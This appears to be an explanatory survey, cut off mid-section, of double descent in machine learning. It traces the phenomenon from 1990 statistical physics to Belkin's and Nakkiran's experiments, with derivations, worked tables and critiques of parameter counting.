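# Double descent: its origins in statistical physics and what it means for generalization in deep learning

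## Overfitting, the bias-variance tradeoff and the peak in test error

In double descent, a model's error on new data first falls as the model grows, then rises to a peak at about the size where the model is just large enough to fit its training data exactly, then falls again. Physicists calculated the peak for simple networks around 1990. Machine learning researchers took it up in 2019, after *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) named the curve and Nakkiran and colleagues reported it in modern neural networks. It drew attention because statistics courses had taught for decades that, past a certain size, a bigger model predicts worse.

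A model that learns to predict from examples is a formula with p adjustable numbers, called parameters (in a neural network, mostly weights). It is trained on n examples, each an input with its answer, or label. Training adjusts the parameters to make the training error small, which is the average error on those n examples. The goal is a low test error, which is the average error on new examples drawn from the same source. Many papers call test error generalization error or risk.

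Real labels contain mistakes and random variation, called label noise, and a flexible enough model can reproduce this noise along with the pattern. A model overfits when it follows the random details of its sample so closely that it predicts new cases worse than a looser fit would have.

### Bias, variance and noise

For squared error there is an exact way to divide up the test error. Suppose each label is y = f(x) + ε, where f is the true rule and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Train on one random sample and the result is a predictor f̂. Train on many such samples and average the predictions at x, and the result is f̄(x). Then, at any input x,

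E[(y − f̂(x))²] = (f̄(x) − f(x))² + E[(f̂(x) − f̄(x))²] + σ².

The first term on the right is the squared bias, the error from the average prediction being wrong. The second is the variance, the error from predictions changing with the training sample. The third is noise in the new label, which no predictor can remove.

The proof does not depend on the model. We write y − f̂ as the sum of ε, f − f̄ and f̄ − f̂, then square it and average. The cross terms vanish because the noise in a new example has mean zero and is independent of the training sample, and because f̄ is by definition the average of f̂.

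In *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) brought this identity to the neural network community and illustrated it with two extreme predictors. One ignores the data and always returns the same function, so its variance is zero and its bias is the difference between that function and the true one. The other connects the data points. At the training inputs it has no bias, since the noise averages out across training sets, but its variance is σ², because each prediction repeats one noisy label.

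Expected squared error is the sum of squared bias, variance and noise. Neal (2019) notes in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* that a classifier's error rate has no such simple additive decomposition, although people use the terms "bias" and "variance" there too.

### The classical U-shaped curve

The bias-variance tradeoff is the further claim that as a model gets larger, its bias falls and its variance keeps rising. If the fall in bias outweighs the rise in variance at first, and the reverse is true later, their sum is U-shaped, and the modeller's job is to find the model size that minimizes it. Geman and colleagues wrote that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance." They reasoned that a network with one hidden unit (an internal node between input and output) can express very few functions, so it is probably biased, while a network with a great many can interpolate the data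 and risks a large variance. Belkin and colleagues quote a textbook's warning, based on this tradeoff, that a model with zero training error "is overfit to the training data and ...".

The bias-variance decomposition does not require bias and variance to move in opposite directions. Recht (2025) points out in *Overfitting to theories of overfitting* that the decomposition always holds for squared loss but is not a tradeoff. If total error stayed fixed, a fall in bias would require a rise in variance, but total error changes from one model to another. Whether variance rises with model size therefore has to be checked for each model.

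Some models clearly show the textbook bias-variance tradeoff. Geman and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour prediction, which averages the labels of the k training points closest to a new input, so a smaller k makes the model more flexible. On an artificial task with 100 training points and two classes on either side of a sine curve, bias rose and variance fell as k grew. The best k was two or three when the boundary between the classes was sharp and eight or nine when it was blurred, so the best compromise shifts toward a less flexible model as noise increases.

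For linear regression with fixed inputs, a theorem likewise shows that variance grows in proportion to the number of parameters, p. But Neal points out that the theorem assumes the least-squares equations have a single solution, which is false once p exceeds the number of training examples, n. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the second descent, which would begin there. Learning theory also supplied upper bounds on test error that grow with the number of parameters. People read these as support for the U-shaped curve, but test error can be low even when its upper bound is high.

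The evidence on neural networks was thinner from the start. Geman and colleagues' networks behaved as expected on the artificial task. Their harder test used 1,200 handwritten digits on a 16-by-16 grid, with each pixel flipped with 20% probability, and training sets of 200 digits. Variance dipped in the largest networks on this test, but they attributed the dip to convergence problems and their choice to stop training early, and they kept the claim that variance grows with network size. Neal reads the same plot as showing that variance falls over roughly the last two thirds of the range.

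The largest network had 24 hidden units and about 6,400 weights, while the 200 digits, with ten output values each, gave it 2,000 numbers to fit. By that count, it was well past the size at which an exact fit becomes possible, which makes the dip more interesting. But the dip is weak evidence, because the last point rests on only ten training runs and early stopping would have kept the networks from fitting exactly anyway.

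Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) measured bias and variance in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*. They trained 50 networks at each width, each on a different resampling of the data, and found that both bias and variance fell as networks widened, even with just 100 training examples. When they split the variance by cause, the part due to the choice of examples rose slowly and then levelled off, while the part due to random starting weights and other randomness in optimization fell enough to lower the total. The trend differed when they made networks deeper instead of wider.

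The classical U-shaped curve describes test error well for some models over some range of sizes. The bias-variance decomposition does not prove that test error follows this curve for model size in general, though it seemed to.

### The double descent curve

A model interpolates when it fits every training example exactly, so that its training error is zero. The interpolation threshold is the point at which a model and its training procedure can only just do this. In the simplest linear models, the threshold is where the number of examples n equals the number of parameters p, so the ratio α = n/p is 1. Beyond the threshold, the model is overparameterized, and many different parameter settings fit the training data exactly.

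As a very small model grows, its test error first falls because it can represent more of the real pattern, then rises as it begins to fit noise. This is the classical U-shaped curve. Test error peaks, sometimes very sharply, at the threshold where training error reaches zero. As the model grows further, training error stays at zero but test error falls again. In the problems they tested, Belkin and colleagues found empirically that it typically ends below the bottom of the U. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that double descent does not mean larger models always generalize better, and lists noise, signal strength, features, optimizer and regularization among the factors that shape the curve.

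The bias-variance decomposition still holds. In the standard account, which Zhao sets out, variance rises sharply near the interpolation threshold and shrinks beyond it. But bias can grow too. For diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise, *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that bias starts to grow before the peak and keeps growing after it, while variance peaks and decays. Test error still descends twice, but the larger model has a bias that the smaller one did not have.

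"Overfitting" covers cases of very different severity. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls it benign when an interpolating model is still right almost everywhere, tempered when the exact fit clearly reduces accuracy but leaves the overall shape intact, and catastrophic when the predictions are wrong everywhere. It classifies the peak of double descent as catastrophic.

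The horizontal axis of the curve can be any of three things:

- **Model size.** Hold n fixed and raise p. The ratio α falls through 1, and the overparameterized side is on the right.
- **Training time.** Hold the model and the data fixed and train for longer. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the pattern over training time as well as capacity. A longer run can fit more of the data, so test error may fall, rise and fall again within one run.
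- **Number of examples.** Hold p fixed and raise n. Now α rises, and the overparameterized side is on the left. A model with room to spare moves toward the threshold as data arrives, so over some range more data can make it worse.

### Why an exact fit with no slack is fragile

Fitting a straight line to two points shows where the peak comes from. Suppose the true rule is y = x and the training inputs are x = 1.0 and x = 1.1. The first label is correct at 1.0, but an error of 0.1 raises the second from 1.1 to 1.2.

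A line has two parameters, an intercept and a slope, so exactly one line passes through the two points. It rises 0.2 over a distance of 0.1, so its slope is 2, while the true slope is 1. At x = 5 it predicts 9 instead of the correct 5, so a label error of 0.1 has caused a prediction error of 4.

The prediction error is large because calculating the slope divides the label error by the small gap between the two inputs. If the second point had been at x = 2.0 with the same label error, the slope would have been wrong by 0.1 and the prediction by 0.4. The line has to fit the wrong label exactly, because passing through two points determines both of its parameters. With a third, correctly labelled example at x = 3, no line passes through all three points, so least squares spreads the misfit among them, and the prediction at x = 5 is off by less than 0.05. Much of that improvement comes from the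 new point's distance from the others, but it also helps that the line no longer has to fit the wrong label exactly.

### Choosing among exact fits

A model can have slack because it has fewer parameters than training examples or because it has more. With more parameters, it still fits every training point, including any that are mislabeled, but it can now do so in many ways, and something has to determine which fit it learns.

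Theorists usually choose the minimum-norm solution, which is the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. The physics papers call it the pseudo-inverse solution. In linear regression, ridge regularization, a penalty on large weights, converges to the same solution as the penalty shrinks to zero. The solution doesn't have to be imposed explicitly, because, as Zhao notes, gradient descent, the standard step-by-step method of reducing training error, reaches it in linear regression if the weights start near zero.

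We can add a third parameter to the line, the weight on a rapid wave. To keep the arithmetic easy, we choose a wave that equals 0 at x = 1.0, 1 at x = 1.1 and 0 again at x = 5. The old line, with intercept −1, slope 2 and no wave, still fits both points, and its squared weights sum to 5. The minimum-norm fit has an intercept of 0.49, a slope of 0.51 and a wave weight of 0.15, for a sum of about 0.52. The table compares this fit with the two-parameter line and with a one-parameter line forced through the origin.

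| Parameters | Error at x = 5 if both labels were correct | Shift caused by the bad label | Total error at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (slope only) | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 2 (slope and intercept) | 0 | +4.00 | +4.00 |
| 3 (with wave, minimum norm) | −1.99 | +0.02 | −1.97 |

The total error is largest with two parameters, where p equals n. With a third parameter, the bad label has little effect at x = 5, because the wave absorbs most of the discrepancy close to where it arose. But two examples cannot determine three weights, and the preference for small weights roughly halves the slope. This introduces bias, which here makes the largest model's total error much higher than the smallest model's.

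The course slides *Interpolation and Double Descent* give a more realistic version, fitting a spline (a smooth curve built from joined pieces) to 20 noisy points from a sine curve while increasing the number of parameters. With 20 parameters, only one spline fits the points exactly, and it may have to be very wiggly. With more than 20, many splines fit exactly, and the smallest sum of squared weights among them goes down as parameters are added, because an exact fit becomes easier to reach.

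In 1992, Geman and colleagues noted that when a polynomial has a higher degree than there are data points, many polynomials fit the data exactly, and the one reached may depend on the algorithm and its starting point. They counted this as a source of variance. Having many possible fits becomes an advantage only when the learning procedure consistently tends toward those that suit the problem. Whatever makes a procedure arrive at one exact fit rather than another is called its inductive bias.

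Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that this fully explains double descent, and that the phenomenon is not specific to neural networks, since simple linear models also produce the curve. His main example is a high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. If the data lie on a straight line, many settings of the coefficients fit perfectly, and the penalty selects the straight line. He notes that penalties that treat all coefficients alike work poorly for such a polynomial, and that textbook demonstrations that favour an intermediate order depend on using such a penalty.

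## Exactly solved models, from the physics of 1990 to modern regression theory

The line through two points shows how one bad label can ruin an exact fit, but not how large the damage is on average or why the peak occurs where n equals p. Answering those questions requires a model of learning simple enough to solve on paper, which physicists had by 1990.

The teacher-student model consists of two networks. The teacher, whose weights are fixed, labels randomly drawn inputs, sometimes with errors. The student adjusts its own weights to fit those labels. With real data nobody knows the true rule, so researchers can only estimate the test error. Here the teacher's weights define the true rule. If both networks are linear, meaning that each outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, the student's error in reproducing the rule is proportional to the squared distance between the two sets of weights.

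Physicists studied this pair in the limit where n and p both go to infinity while their ratio α = n/p stays fixed. They were used to such limits from studying matter, where a gas has too many molecules to track but its pressure hardly varies from one sample to the next. Similarly, when n and p are large, random differences between training sets average out, and the test error depends on α, the noise level and little else. The usual limit in statistics holds p fixed while n grows, which sends α to infinity, far from the threshold, and so misses the peak.

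### From a simulated peak to a calculated one

*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the peak to a simulation from 1989. In *Linear and nonlinear extension of the pseudo-inverse solution for learning Boolean functions*, Vallet, Cailton and Refregier trained classifiers on artificial data by minimum-norm linear regression. As they added examples, the error fell, rose to a peak and fell again.

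A year later, Opper, Kinzel and colleagues gave the first theory in *On the ability of the optimal perceptron to generalise* (1990). They proved that, in particular settings and as p goes to infinity, the minimum-norm solution for a perceptron, a network with a single layer of weights, improves as soon as α moves away from 1.

Also in 1990, Krogh and Hertz, in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, followed a linear student throughout training. Their solution shows what goes wrong at α = 1.

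### Why α = 1 is special

Let v be the teacher's weights minus the student's. If the student starts from zero weights and learns by gradient descent from correct labels, v shrinks according to

dv/dt = −Av,

where A is the input correlation matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the product of inputs i and j, summed over the training examples and divided by p. The equation separates along the eigenvectors of A, which are p perpendicular directions in the space of weights. Along each direction the gap shrinks independently, as e^(−λt). The eigenvalue λ measures how much the training inputs vary in that direction. Where λ is zero they don't vary at all, and the student learns nothing.

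For large p and independent random inputs, the nonzero eigenvalues lie between (1 − √α)² and (1 + √α)². When α is below 1, a fraction 1 − α of the eigenvalues are exactly zero, because n examples can cover only n of the p directions. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue, λ, is about 0.17 at α = 2, 0.09 at α = 0.5 and 0.002 at α = 1.1, and it approaches zero as α approaches 1. The slowest direction takes a time of about 1/λ to learn, or 6 units at α = 2 and 420 at α = 1.1. At α = 1, the error shrinks only as 1/√t. Physicists call this slowdown near α = 1 critical slowing down and know it from phase transitions.

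Slow learning does not by itself produce a peak. Suppose the teacher makes no errors, training runs to the end, and error is scaled so that an untrained student has an error of 1. The final error is then 1 − α below the threshold and 0 above it, so it falls linearly to zero and stays there as examples are added. All of the error below the threshold comes from directions that the training inputs never covered.

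Label noise creates the peak. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky, 2020) calculates its effect along each direction. If the label errors have variance σ², a student that trains to the end gains an error of σ²/λ along every direction with a nonzero λ. Dividing by a small λ magnifies the label errors, just as dividing by a small gap between the inputs magnified the error in one label in the two-point line example.

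Near α = 1, many directions have λ just above zero, and the noise along them is very large. Adding examples raises the smallest eigenvalues, which explains the improvement above the threshold. Adding parameters causes the second descent. It creates directions in which λ is exactly zero, and the student can't fit noise there because it never moves along them. It also moves the nonzero eigenvalues away from zero.

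### Two kinds of noise

Krogh and Hertz also studied noise in 1990, but they left the labels correct and randomly perturbed the student's weights during training. Above the threshold, this adds an error that diverges as α decreases toward 1. Below the threshold, the weights wander at random along the uncovered directions, so the error grows for as long as training continues. The divergence near α = 1 is related to the double descent peak, but with weight noise, the error curve has no second descent on the overparameterized side.

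*Generalization in a linear perceptron in the presence of noise* (Krogh and Hertz, 1992) introduced the noise that matters for double descent by making the teacher unreliable. The student then starts to overfit after a finite period of training, and its test error rises.

Krogh and Hertz point out in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* that this kind of noise need not come from mistakes in the labels, because it can also model a rule that the student cannot represent. This probably explains the earlier peaks in classification. A classifier trained by linear regression fits a weighted sum to labels of plus or minus one. No weighted sum can match those labels everywhere, so the classifier can show a peak even when the teacher makes no mistakes.

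### The curve in two formulas

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, derived the bias and variance of the minimum-norm solution for a wide range of input distributions. In the simplest case the inputs are independent of one another and have equal variance. Let r² be the sum of the teacher's squared weights and σ² the variance of the label noise. The excess error, which is the test error minus the unavoidable noise σ² in each new label, tends to

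- r²(1 − α) + σ²α/(1 − α) when α is below 1,
- σ²/(α − 1) when α is above 1.

The term with r² is squared bias. It is the 1 − α of Krogh and Hertz again, the part of the teacher that the training inputs never covered. The terms with σ² are variance. For r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the formulas give these values, in order of increasing model size:

| Parameters per example | α | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error |
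|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.91 | 1.1 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 1.11 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 2.25 | 2.35 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

A student that always answered zero would have an excess error of r², which is 1 here. For any α between 0.75 and 1.25, the trained student has a larger excess error than this.

Squared bias and variance add up to the excess error in every row, so the bias-variance identity still holds. Variance peaks at the threshold, however, so the claim that it keeps rising with model size is false. A model with twice as many parameters as examples has exactly the same variance as one with half as many. Bias is zero for the small models and grows with every parameter added past the threshold, which is the opposite of the textbook account.

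In these figures, the training inputs are fixed and only the label noise varies. If we also average over the inputs, as the usual form of the identity does, then below the threshold r²α(1 − α) moves from squared bias to variance. The variance at α = 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 becomes 2.34, 0.50 and 0.12, and it still falls on both sides of the peak.

### When a bigger model is better

Double descent does not imply that larger models are always better, as the last row of the table shows. As p grows without limit with n fixed, the variance vanishes but the squared bias approaches r², so the student ends up no better than one that always predicts zero. In the table's example, the best size past the threshold is two parameters per training example, which gives an excess error of 0.75, while a model a quarter of that size has an excess error of 0.25. If the noise is at least as strong as the signal (σ²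 ≥ r²), every overparameterized student does worse than predicting zero.

Part of the trouble is that the comparison changes the task as the model grows, whereas in practice people enlarge a model while the task stays the same. As p grows, the teacher grows too, and the same total signal spreads over more inputs, so the n training examples cover a shrinking share of it.

Hastie and colleagues solved two cases closer to that situation. In one, the teacher uses more inputs than the student receives. A larger student receives more of them, so its bias can fall as well as its variance, and the lowest error overall can lie beyond the threshold. This happens only if the signal is stronger than the noise and the hidden part of the rule is large enough. Even then, the error rises again if p grows far enough.

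In the other case, every input is a noisy reading of a few underlying variables, and the labels depend only on those variables. Photographs are roughly like this, since neighbouring pixels largely repeat one another. Each added input gives the student another reading of the same few variables. For natural settings, the error falls throughout the overparameterized range and is lowest in the limit of infinite size.

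The models differ in how the teacher's weights are distributed over the directions of the input space. If the weights are spread evenly, test error reaches a second minimum and then rises again, but if they are concentrated in the few directions where the inputs vary most, adding parameters can keep lowering it. The formulas therefore explain why a second descent exists, but whether it ends below the first minimum depends on the data.

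### What removes the peak

The peak comes from dividing noise by small eigenvalues, so anything that prevents this division removes the peak. Krogh and Hertz showed that weight decay of strength c divides the noise along each direction by λ + c instead of λ. The best c is the noise variance divided by the mean squared weight of the teacher (σ²/r² in the units of the formulas above). It does not depend on the eigenvalues, so the same c is best at every α.

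Advani and colleagues give the resulting error in closed form. In the example from the table, the best c is 0.25. This value cuts the excess error from 2.35 to 0.43 at α = 0.9 and from 2.50 to 0.35 at α = 1.1. The reduction is much smaller away from the threshold, from 0.75 to 0.64 at α = 0.5 and from 0.25 to 0.18 at α = 2. The error now falls steadily as the number of examples grows.

σ² and r² are unknown in real problems, but Hastie and colleagues proved that cross-validation, which tunes the penalty by predicting each training example from the others, does as well in the limit as the best penalty computed from them. They also found that when the student is given only some of the teacher's inputs, the tuned model can reach its lowest error around α = 1, where the model without a penalty does worst.

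Early stopping works because the student learns slowest along the directions with the smallest eigenvalues, which magnify noise the most. If training stops in time, the student's weights have hardly moved along them. With a signal five times as strong as the noise, Advani and colleagues found that the error from stopping at the best time was within 3% of the error from optimal weight decay, with the largest gap around α = 1. When the inputs, noise and teacher weights are all Gaussian, no algorithm can beat optimal weight decay, so early stopping is close to the best possible.

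It requires small starting weights, because training never changes the student's weights along directions that the training data don't cover. Krogh and Hertz calculated in 1990 that random starting weights as large as the teacher's double the noise-free error below the threshold.

The peak depends not only on the numbers of parameters and training examples but also on which solution the learning procedure selects. The perceptron of maximal stability chooses the boundary with the widest margin between itself and the nearest training examples. Loog and colleagues cite calculations from 1990 onward in which this perceptron's error falls steadily, without a peak, and experiments in which a close relative, the linear support vector machine, behaves the same way.

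### From linear students to nonlinear networks

All of these formulas concern models that are linear in their weights. Hastie and colleagues connect them to neural networks by noting that some very wide networks change their weights so little during training that a linear approximation around the starting weights describes them well. Such a network uses only the features determined by its random starting weights, whereas networks in ordinary use also learn features. Hastie and colleagues caution that feature learning could change the behaviour significantly.

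Advani and colleagues used simulations to test the linear theory on networks with a layer of nonlinear hidden units. They fixed the input weights at random values and trained only the output weights. A teacher network with 30 hidden units generated 300 training examples, with noise as strong as the signal, and the student networks had between 1 and 16,326 hidden units. Test error rose most late in training for students with about 300 hidden units, where the number of trainable weights matches the number of examples, as the linear theory predicts. With early stopping, the largest student did best. After long training, the best student had only about 60 hidden units, so at this noise level test error in the second descent never fell below its minimum in the first.

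*A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning* (Spigler, Geiger and colleagues, 2018) draws an analogy between networks that train all their layers and granular matter. Grains packed densely enough have no room left to avoid pressing against one another, and they jam into a solid. An example the network has not yet fitted corresponds to grains pressing together, and the training error corresponds to the energy of the packing. A network with too few parameters for its examples jams, which means that its training error stays above zero.

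In one experiment, networks with five hidden layers were trained to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. As the networks grew, the test error fell, then rose to a sharp cusp at the jamming point, where the networks became large enough to fit the training data perfectly, then fell slowly. Early stopping removed the cusp. The jamming point was not at n = p, where the number of training examples equals the number of parameters. With random labels, the number of parameters needed for a perfect fit grew in proportion to n, while with real digits it was much smaller and grew more slowly. The parameter count alone therefore doesn't locate the peak in a deep network, because the threshold depends on the structure of the data.

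The jamming argument predicts where fitting becomes possible, but it does not yield the test error. In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) derived a test error curve for a network that learns features. The network has one hidden layer of units that square their inputs. Its width grows in proportion to the input dimension, and n grows as the square of that dimension. With label noise, the test error shows double descent as examples are added. The derivation relies on simplifying assumptions, which they checked numerically but left to later work to prove. For deep nonlinear networks in general, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* still describes a complete theory as elusive.

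### Who saw it first

When Belkin and colleagues named the curve in 2019, they discussed its "historical absence" and suggested that earlier researchers had overlooked it. Loog and colleagues objected in a letter to the journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They pointed to the physics of 1989 and 1990 and to *Classifiers in almost empty spaces*, in which Duin (2000) plotted error against the number of features on real data and obtained curves much like those in the 2019 paper. They acknowledged that Belkin and colleagues had gone significantly further by showing double descent in two-layer neural networks and random forests.

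Belkin and colleagues responded in the same journal with *Reply to Loog et al* (2020), subtitled "Looking beyond the peaking phenomenon". The subtitle suggests a fair way to divide the credit. The peak, its cause and the improvement on either side of it had been known for decades, at least for linear models, but the expectation that a model far past the threshold would be the best choice came later. In the paper that explained how weight decay suppresses noise, Krogh and Hertz also argued that nonlinear networks with more weights than examples should not be expected to generalize well, and noted that this agreed with the folklore of the time.

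## Controlled experiments on neural networks and other learners

The exactly solved models show why an interpolating model can improve as it grows, but nearly all of them are linear in their weights. The evidence for networks that learn all their weights from real data is experimental, and most of the early results came from two 2019 papers.

### Random features, a small network and random forests

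Belkin and colleagues began with a model close to the solved ones, called "random Fourier features". It is a two-layer network with random, fixed first-layer weights, in which each hidden unit computes a wave-like function of the input. They trained only the second layer, by minimum-norm least squares, on 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Test error followed the classical U and then peaked at 10,000 features, equal to the number of training images, where the predictor was useless for classifying new digits. With more features, test error fell below the bottom of the U, and it was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features. Photographs, speech and text gave similar curves.

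Their explanation is that the smoothest function that fits the data is often the best guess, and that a larger class of functions contains smoother exact fits. The size of the coefficients roughly measures how unsmooth a fit is. If the explanation is right, the coefficients should be largest at the threshold and shrink beyond it, which is what they found. As a small illustration, they fitted ten data points with random features that are flat on one side of a cutoff and rise in a straight line on the other. The norm of the coefficients (the square root of their summed squares, scaled for the number of features) was about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000, and the curve fitted with 4,000 looked smoother.

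They also proved a bound on the error of an exact fit, which is tighter when the norm is smaller. The proof assumes noiseless labels, but the peak is strongest when the labels are noisy.

Next they trained all the weights of a network with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits. The network had to fit ten output values per digit, or 40,000 numbers in total, and the threshold appeared at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. The jamming experiments showed that a count like this does not locate the threshold in deeper networks.

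In their neural network experiment, Belkin and colleagues started each network below the threshold from the trained weights of a smaller one, because small networks train erratically. Above the threshold they used random starting weights. The initialization method therefore changed exactly where the curve turned, which makes it a possible confound. When they repeated the experiment with random starts throughout, the results were much noisier, but double descent was still visible. They conjectured that ordinary training tends to find small-norm fits in such networks, as it does in linear regression.

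The last group of experiments used decision trees instead of neural networks. A decision tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, and predicts the average label in each. Belkin and colleagues enlarged a single tree until it fitted 10,000 digits, then averaged more and more such trees into a random forest. Test error again descended twice, as it did with boosting, which builds trees in sequence to correct earlier errors.

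### Modern architectures and effective model complexity

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for double descent in architectures that practitioners used. Their main example was ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, which they built in many widths up to the standard one. They trained each network on the 50,000 small training photographs of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes, after deliberately mislabeling 15% of them. Training lasted 4,000 epochs, or passes through the data. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak around the width where training error approached zero, and fell again.

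Simpler convolutional networks also showed peaks, as did Transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) trained to translate. The peak moved toward larger models with more label noise, more training examples, or random cropping and flipping of the images, all of which make the training set harder to fit. The peak's position therefore depends on the data and the training procedure as well as on the network.

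To capture this, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure T as the largest number of examples on which it reaches near-zero training error:

EMC(T) = max { n : average training error of T on n examples ≤ ε }.

Here T includes everything from the architecture to the number of epochs, and the labeled examples come from a given distribution. They hypothesized that any change that raises EMC lowers test error when EMC is sufficiently below or above n, but may lower or raise it when EMC is close to n.

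They acknowledged that they set ε to 0.1 without a principled reason, had no formal definition of "sufficiently", and did not fully understand what determines the width of the critical interval around n. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because one can always widen the interval to cover an unexpected rise in error. EMC is also often impossible to calculate, especially for overparameterized models, according to Allerbo and Schön (2026) in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*.

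Effective model complexity (EMC) predicts where a peak should occur but doesn't explain why. Nakkiran and colleagues suggested that a model with just enough capacity to fit its training data exactly is fragile, like a line through two points. One of their experiments is consistent with this. They combined the votes of five separately trained networks, which averages out differences between training runs, and this helped most near the threshold. They still called the mechanism in deep networks an important open question.

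### Longer training and more data

Longer training raises EMC, so the hypothesis also applies to double descent within a single training run. Nakkiran and colleagues observed this in ResNet18s trained with 20% label noise. In a large network, test error fell, rose and fell again. In a medium-sized network that could only just fit the data, it fell and then rose, and in a small network it kept falling. In some runs with 10% noise, the final error was lower than the first minimum, so stopping at the first sign of overfitting would have produced a worse model.

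In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained three fully connected networks, with two, four and six hidden layers, on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong. They tracked correctly and wrongly labelled images separately. Only the largest network showed double descent. For about the first 100 epochs, it learned only the correct labels. Then it began to fit the wrong ones, and its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000. After that the test loss started to fall, although the network already fitted the wrong labels well.

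The two smaller networks trained for a million epochs and fit both kinds of label about as well as the largest did, but their test loss never fell a second time, so an exact fit is evidently not enough to produce a second descent. To reconcile this with the EMC hypothesis, one would have to say that both networks were still inside the critical interval, which shows how little the hypothesis rules out.

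Kubo and colleagues then compared the average internal activity for correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class. In the deeper layers of the two larger networks, the two averages diverged, and activity for correctly classified test images stayed close to that for correctly labelled images. They propose that a small part of the network handles the real pattern while the rest memorizes the errors. However, the four-layer network separated the images about as well as the six-layer one and had no second descent. They also found a single unit in the largest network whose activity became very large at about the time the second descent began. The smaller networks developed such units too, but much later and without a second descent, so the evidence for a link is mostly the timing in one network.

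Nakkiran and colleagues report that adding training data lowers the whole curve of test error against model size and moves its peak toward larger models. For a model just past the old peak, the second effect can outweigh the first. When they trained translation Transformers on 4,000 and on 18,000 German–English sentence pairs, the networks trained on more data predicted worse at some model sizes. In convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the two effects roughly cancelled over a range of sizes, so even four times the data did not help there. For models well away from the threshold, more data helped as usual.

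### Dependence on label noise and on training to the end

Nakkiran and colleagues saw every form of double descent most strongly when they added label noise. Without it, ResNets on CIFAR-10 showed only a plateau near the threshold. When they varied model size, peaks did appear without added noise on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, and in translation. However, their summary of results lists no case of double descent over training time without added noise.

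They argued that label noise is only a proxy for how hard the labels are to learn. If a fixed rule changed some labels in a way too complicated for the network to learn, the network would behave as it does with random errors. Krogh and Hertz had made the same point about linear students, and the peaks on CIFAR-100 are consistent with this argument.

The case for double descent over training time is weaker. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) reproduced it within a single training run, but it vanished when they removed the label noise. The network's internal representation of the images got worse as test error rose, and the wrong labels dominated the updates to the final layer as test error fell again. The researchers attribute the effect to a non-standard training recipe and warn against generalizing from it.

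Early stopping removes most of these effects, as the linear theory would suggest. When Nakkiran and colleagues stopped each run at its best point, they still found a peak in test error as model size increased in at least one setting, ResNets on CIFAR-100 without added noise, but they never saw more data hurt performance. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that this weakens the case for double descent's practical relevance, and that its value lies in the methods and measures it prompted.

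The peak also depends on predicting with a single network. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-10, eight at each width. With 20% label noise, the average test loss of the individual networks peaked near the threshold. They then approximated a Bayesian prediction, which averages over many settings of the weights according to how plausible each is given the data, and found no pronounced peak. With completely random labels, at a width near the peak, individual networks had a mean loss of 8.66, while the Bayesian average had a loss of 2.30. Giving all ten classes equal probability produces the same loss, which is the best achievable with random labels.

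This suggests that much of the peak comes from making confident predictions based on one arbitrary fit. Averaging may not explain the whole effect, since the Bayesian method also favors small weights, as weight decay does. When Cheng and Spiegel averaged up to 16 ordinary networks on random labels instead, the loss still rose between two widths near the threshold.

### The objection to counting parameters

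A single decision tree cannot have more leaves than training examples. To add parameters beyond that point, Belkin and colleagues had to add trees, so the horizontal axis of their forest plot counts leaves up to the threshold and trees after it. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, varied the two separately. Adding leaves with the number of trees fixed gave an error curve that was U-shaped or that fell and levelled off, while adding trees with the number of leaves per tree fixed only lowered the error. The peak appeared where the plot switched from leaves to trees, and switching earlier could move or remove it. Boosting behaved the same way.

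Curth and colleagues proved that, once p exceeds n in the random-feature experiment, the minimum-norm solution makes the same predictions as a two-step procedure. The first step condenses the p features into n combinations without using the labels, and the second fits one coefficient to each combination by ordinary least squares. Past the threshold, the number of fitted coefficients therefore stays at n, and extra features only improve the combinations. By setting the number of combinations separately from the number of features, they could produce several peaks, or a second descent in models that never interpolate.

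They went on to replace p with an effective number of parameters. In all these methods a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights s₁(x), …, sₙ(x) that depend on the input x. Over m test inputs, the effective number is

p_eff = (n/m) × the sum of all the squared weights sᵢ(x)² over the m inputs.

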